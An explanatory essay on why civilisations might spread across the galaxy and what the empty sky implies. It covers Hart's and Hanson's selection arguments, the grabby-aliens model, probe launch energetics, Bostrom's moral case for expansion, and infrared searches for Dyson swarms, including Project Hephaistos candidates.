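An efficient city-state, a population absorbed in virtual worlds and a mind that thinks ever more slowly could all manage with one star. But a galaxy would still fill up if one group in one civilisation preferred to spread and kept doing so, even if it had no shortage of resources.

### One persistent expander

In 1975, Michael Hart calculated that settlers could cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. He also considered the objection that aliens might not be interested. In a passage quoted by Wright and colleagues, he answered that lack of interest could explain why the inhabitants of a planet of the star Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC. It doesn't explain why their descendants made the same choice a thousand years later and in every period since, or why the inhabitants of planets around Sirius and Procyon did so too. Wright's group uses the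 term "monocultural fallacy" for assuming that a habit one culture might have applies to every culture of every species for all time.

Suppose 1,000 civilisations arise in a galaxy and each is 99 percent likely to stay at home for good. The chance that all of them stay is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. For even odds that nobody leaves, each would have to be 99.93 percent likely to stay.

This arithmetic assumes that civilisations choose independently. Ćirković therefore prefers explanations in which a single cause acts on many civilisations at once, such as gamma-ray bursts that sterilise much of the galaxy. The arithmetic also assumes there are many civilisations. If only ten ever arose, the chance that all of them stayed would be 90 percent. The empty sky may mean that civilisations are rare, as Hart concluded, and in that case it is weak evidence of what they want.

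The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by replacing settlers with self-copying probes. If each probe built two copies, only about 37 generations would produce one for each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, so the pace of expansion would depend mainly on travel time.

Hart's and Tipler's arguments don't depend on energy use continuing to grow. Wright's group points out that Europeans crossed the Atlantic in small numbers, for social and political reasons, once they had ships that could make the journey, and not because Europe was full. A civilisation whose energy demand levelled off centuries ago could expand in the same way.

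Expansion might still stall. In some models, colonies that have lost interest in expanding surround those that haven't and block their spread, which leaves large parts of the galaxy empty. Wright's group replies that stellar drift would carry a surrounded colony past new stars.

### Competition at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson describes "seeds" that travel to "oases" around stars, grow into colonies and launch new seeds. If nobody can enforce ownership of empty oases, the first to arrive takes them, so only colonists who expand at the fastest pace they can sustain stay near the leading edge.

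Suppose some colonies wait 400 years before launching ships and others wait 100, and both send them 10 light years at a tenth of light speed. The first group advances 10 light years every 500 years and the second every 200. After 100,000 years the first group has gone 2,000 light years and the second 5,000, so only colonies that launch sooner live at the frontier, however many civilisations began by waiting longer. Hanson uses this reasoning to predict how long colonists stay, how many ships they launch and how far the ships fly, without knowing anything about the colonists' biology or values.

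The "burning" in the title refers to colonists using resources for speed instead of for living well. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), a blog, questions how much they would burn. It imagines "Locusts", who care only about spreading, competing with "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with happy people. It argues that the Eudaimonians would lose little, because they could spread as fast as possible at first and create the happy lives later. The speed of light also limits the Locusts' advantage. Going from 90 to 99 percent of light speed takes 4.7 times as much energy and adds only a tenth more speed, so a Locust that burned everything it had would barely pull ahead.

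Selection also works only if colonies differ in how fast they spread and pass those differences on to the colonies they found. If a civilisation sent out identical machines with well-protected instructions, the colonies would differ little, so selection would have little effect and the civilisation's original aims could persist across the galaxy. Biological settlers, or machines that rewrote themselves, would vary much more.

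### Grabby aliens

Hanson later turned the idea into a three-parameter model that can be fitted to data. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines a "grabby" civilisation as one that expands in every direction at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it takes and stops only where it meets another. New civilisations like ours don't arise inside its territory. All other civilisations are quiet, and a small fraction of them turn grabby.

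The first describes how the chance of a civilisation appearing rises with time. Some steps in evolution may be so unlikely that most planets die before they happen. If a planet must pass *n* such "hard steps", its chance of finishing within a time *T* is proportional to

*T*^*n*

On the few planets that complete all *n* hard steps in time, each step and the time left over at the end take up, on average, 1/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about 4 steps (5.4/1.1 − 1). Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about 12. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle estimate.

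They set the second parameter, how often grabby civilisations arise, by treating today (13.8 billion years after the Big Bang) as a typical date for one to begin. They argue that this works even if humanity never becomes grabby, just as a person can judge a planet's gravity from how high they could jump, without actually jumping.

The third is the speed of expansion, which they infer from the fact that we see no such civilisations. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, light from a civilisation that begins a billion light years away reaches us after a billion years. If its frontier moves at half the speed of light, we could see it for another billion years before it arrives. At 90 percent of light speed, we could see it for only about 110 million years. Fast-expanding civilisations are therefore rarely visible before they arrive, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations,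 if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

Their evidence that such civilisations exist is that humanity seems to have appeared early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long. If a civilisation must pass six hard steps to arise, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing one, so most civilisations should appear in the far future. Grabby civilisations would explain why we appeared so early, because they will soon fill the space where later ones could have arisen. By the model's estimates, they already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

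The ratio of quiet civilisations to grabby ones is the important number for the question of who stays at home. The table shows how high this ratio must be before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation in a given place. The table assumes six hard steps and, where the lifetime matters, that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years.

| Where the other quiet civilisation is | Ratio if expansion is near light speed | Ratio at half light speed |
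|---|---|---|
| Active anywhere we could in principle see | over 1,000 | over 250 |
| In our galaxy at any time so far | over 10,000 | over 1,250 |
| Active in our galaxy now | over 10 million | over 2.5 million |

This is a serious problem for Ćirković's galaxy of compact city-states. If the cities last almost indefinitely, the middle row applies to them, and having 100 in our galaxy would require at least 125,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one. People who think humanity has a good chance of spreading should expect no neighbours. When one of the four authors asked Twitter users about humanity's chances of spreading, the median answer implied about 2.5 quiet civilisations for every grabby one.

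The argument from earliness is the weakest part. If planets can support advanced life for at most 10 billion years, perhaps because small stars make poor hosts, humanity falls somewhere in the first 11 percent of civilisations, which is early but not very surprising. Hanson and colleagues also mention the self-indication assumption, a rule of reasoning that treats our existence as evidence for a universe with many observers. It favours higher ratios of quiet to expanding civilisations. The estimate of expansion speed depends on expansion being easy to see, which Ivliev disputes. If machines spread without changing how stars look, we can't infer from an empty sky how fast they move or whether they are moving at all.

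### The energy needed for a launch

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate what it would take to send self-copying probes directly from one star system to every galaxy within reach. They assume that people can eventually copy anything in nature and automate any task. Since an acorn of about a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, they allow 30 grams for a self-copying machine.

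Most of a probe's mass is the fuel it needs to stop. If rocket exhaust leaves at a fraction *w* of light speed, braking a final mass *m* from speed *v* takes a starting mass of

*m* × [(1 + *v*/*c*)/(1 − *v*/*c*)]^(1/(2*w*))

For fusion, *w* is 0.084. At 80 percent of light speed, the bracket is 1.8/0.2 = 9 and the exponent is 5.9, so 30 grams needs about 14 tonnes. The paper rounds this up to 15. Launchers at home supply the kinetic energy, which the table compares with humanity's present energy use.

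| Braking rocket | Speed | Launch mass | Energy of motion | Humanity uses as much in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50 percent of light speed | 35 tonnes | 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules | 9 months |
| Nuclear fusion | 80 percent | 15 tonnes | 9.0 × 10²⁰ joules | 17 months |
| Antimatter | 99 percent | 5 kilograms | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules | 1.6 days |

The six hours in the title are six hours of the Sun's output. If collectors turn a third of that light into power and launchers waste half of that power, the rest is enough to launch about 1.5 billion fusion probes. Six hours of sunlight is a small amount of energy only for a civilisation that already has a Dyson swarm. Humanity would need about 13 billion years to use that much at its present rate.

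The 30-gram machine is a guess, since nobody can build anything like it. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit is 500 tonnes, about 17 million times heavier, which they take from a detailed 1980 design for a self-copying probe. If everything else grew in proportion, the launches would use about 11,000 years of sunlight instead of six hours, which is still a tiny fraction of the Sun's lifetime. They admit that their assumptions about fission rockets are the least cautious, because small losses of efficiency greatly increase the fuel needed.

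They also run the calculation backwards and find that probes from millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now, so explaining why nobody in the Milky Way expanded is not enough to explain why we see no probes. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a model by the astronomer David Kipping that reduces this problem to three quantities: how often a galaxy produces its first expander, how fast expanders travel and when they begin. Kipping leaves out their means of travel because guesses about advanced technology tend to become outdated.

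### A moral reason to go

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to expand that doesn't depend on shortage. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that unused starlight is a loss, because its energy could have supported people with good lives. He cautiously estimated that about 100 trillion potential lives are lost for each second we delay settling our supercluster of galaxies.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling space quickly. Stars last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose less than 1 percent of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. On his reasoning, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth more than settling space 10 million years sooner.

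His argument depends on two disputed judgements. One is that failing to create a happy person is a loss, although nobody exists to suffer it. Many philosophers reject this. The other is that life in space would be good on balance. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, treats this as a question to settle before recommending colonies. Phil Torres expects a colonised universe to be violent and thinks settlement could make human extinction more likely.

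Even if most people reject Bostrom's view, a few who hold it and can launch probes could act on it. Unlike a need for energy, their motive doesn't end when a civilisation has enough for itself. They would need to settle space with inhabitants who can live good lives, because machines that only mine or observe would not achieve their aim.

### What might hold expanders back

A united society could forbid anyone to leave. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) accepts that selection determines what happens at the frontier only if our descendants fail to coordinate. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but both compete on larger scales. The best time to impose a ban would be while everyone still lived around one star, within the rulers' reach.

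But the ban would have to last. A ban with a one-in-a-million chance of lapsing each year would have a 63 percent chance of lapsing within a million years. To have even odds of lasting a billion years, it would need a yearly chance of lapsing below one in a billion. Enforcement would also become harder as the society grew richer. A group with a billionth of the Sun's output could launch one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes in about 80 minutes.

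Ćirković suggests that neighbours might stop an expanding group that its own society had let go. To do this everywhere, they would need a presence everywhere. Wright's group makes the same point about the "berserkers" of science fiction, machines that roam the galaxy destroying life. A fleet able to suppress every expander would itself be a civilisation that had spread across the galaxy. Containment could therefore keep a galaxy quiet and empty of settlers, but some civilisation would still have expanded.

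A civilisation that wanted only knowledge or early warning could send probes to watch without settling. Probes would serve many of the motives for exploring, and we might not have noticed them. But they wouldn't be enough for a group that wanted more inhabitants or more computing, and Hart's argument requires only one such group.

### Searching for waste heat

An expanding group that used a great deal of energy could not hide its waste heat. In 2015, Wright and colleagues published a search for such heat in about 100,000 galaxies, using images from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky in infrared. No galaxy had a civilisation that turned more than 85 percent of the galaxy's starlight into heat, and only 50 galaxies gave off enough infrared for the share to exceed 50 percent. Dust warmed by young stars also gives off infrared and is the more likely explanation for those 50.

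A civilisation could use a tenth of its galaxy's starlight, the output of billions of stars, and still be well below the limit. But most galaxies are about 10 billion years old. If settlers fill one in 100 million years, the shorter of the Wright group's estimates, only about 1 percent should be partly settled and the rest either empty or full. If persistent expanders were common and used all the light they could, the survey should have found many full galaxies. The result is evidence against that combination, but it doesn't show whether expanders are rare or just use little energy.

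Searches for Dyson swarms around single stars are more recent. In 2024 Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, examined about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. It found seven that gave off more infrared than expected, as if something at 100 to 300 K had absorbed 7 to 17 percent of their light. All were red dwarfs, which almost never have enough warm dust to explain the excess. The team later added three more candidates.

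WISE's images are too blurred to separate a star from a distant galaxy almost directly behind it. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025), Ren, Garrett and Siemion used networks of radio telescopes to show that a radio source near candidate G was a galaxy with an active black hole. They suggested that all seven candidates might be ordinary stars in front of dusty galaxies.

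The James Webb Space Telescope, which takes far sharper infrared images, then observed candidates D and E, neither of which had a radio source. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports that each has a galaxy about one arcsecond away on the sky, the width of a small coin seen from a few kilometres. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, the star supplies only about 2 percent of the light from candidate D, and the galaxy supplies the rest. A Dyson swarm at the estimated temperature would lie too close to its star for Webb to separate the two, but the stars themselves show no excess infrared light.

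Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, searched older images of the nine candidates other than G for faint neighbours and for infrared light centred to one side of the star. The status of the candidates after all three studies is as follows.

| Candidates | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D, E, G | A background galaxy confirmed by sharper images |
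| B, C | Strong signs of a background galaxy |
| A | Probably a background galaxy, from a radio source in line with the star |
| H, J | Marginal signs |
| F, I | No obvious sign |

Candidates F and I are weaker than they look, because Ren and colleagues' checks had found no obvious contamination in D and E either.

The project had expected only two or three such coincidences. It estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy close behind them, and applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths. But some of those stars were detectable only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars instead gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too many, since other checks would have removed some of the galaxies, but they find it entirely possible that dusty galaxies explain every candidate.

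If the remaining candidates fail, that will be evidence that swarms capturing a tenth or more of a star's light are rare near us. Smaller swarms would be much harder to recognise, because ordinary dust discs can turn up to about 1 percent of a star's light into infrared. A swarm that captured a thousandth would look like dust, yet around a star like the Sun it would supply about 19 billion times the power humanity uses now. Gurovich takes the failure to find any swarm as a sign that civilisations never reach the energy use of a star, but we would also find none if there were no other civilisations nearby.

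Heat searches can't detect machines that spread widely and use little power. Ivliev accepts that these searches make energy-hungry civilisations on the scale of a galaxy look rare, but argues that finding low-power machines requires looking for objects they may have left behind. Davies and Wagner have proposed looking for artefacts in detailed spacecraft photographs of the Moon. Few such searches exist. Ćirković starts his review of the Fermi question from the absence of visitors, but calls that premise "an act of faith" because so much of the solar system is unexamined.
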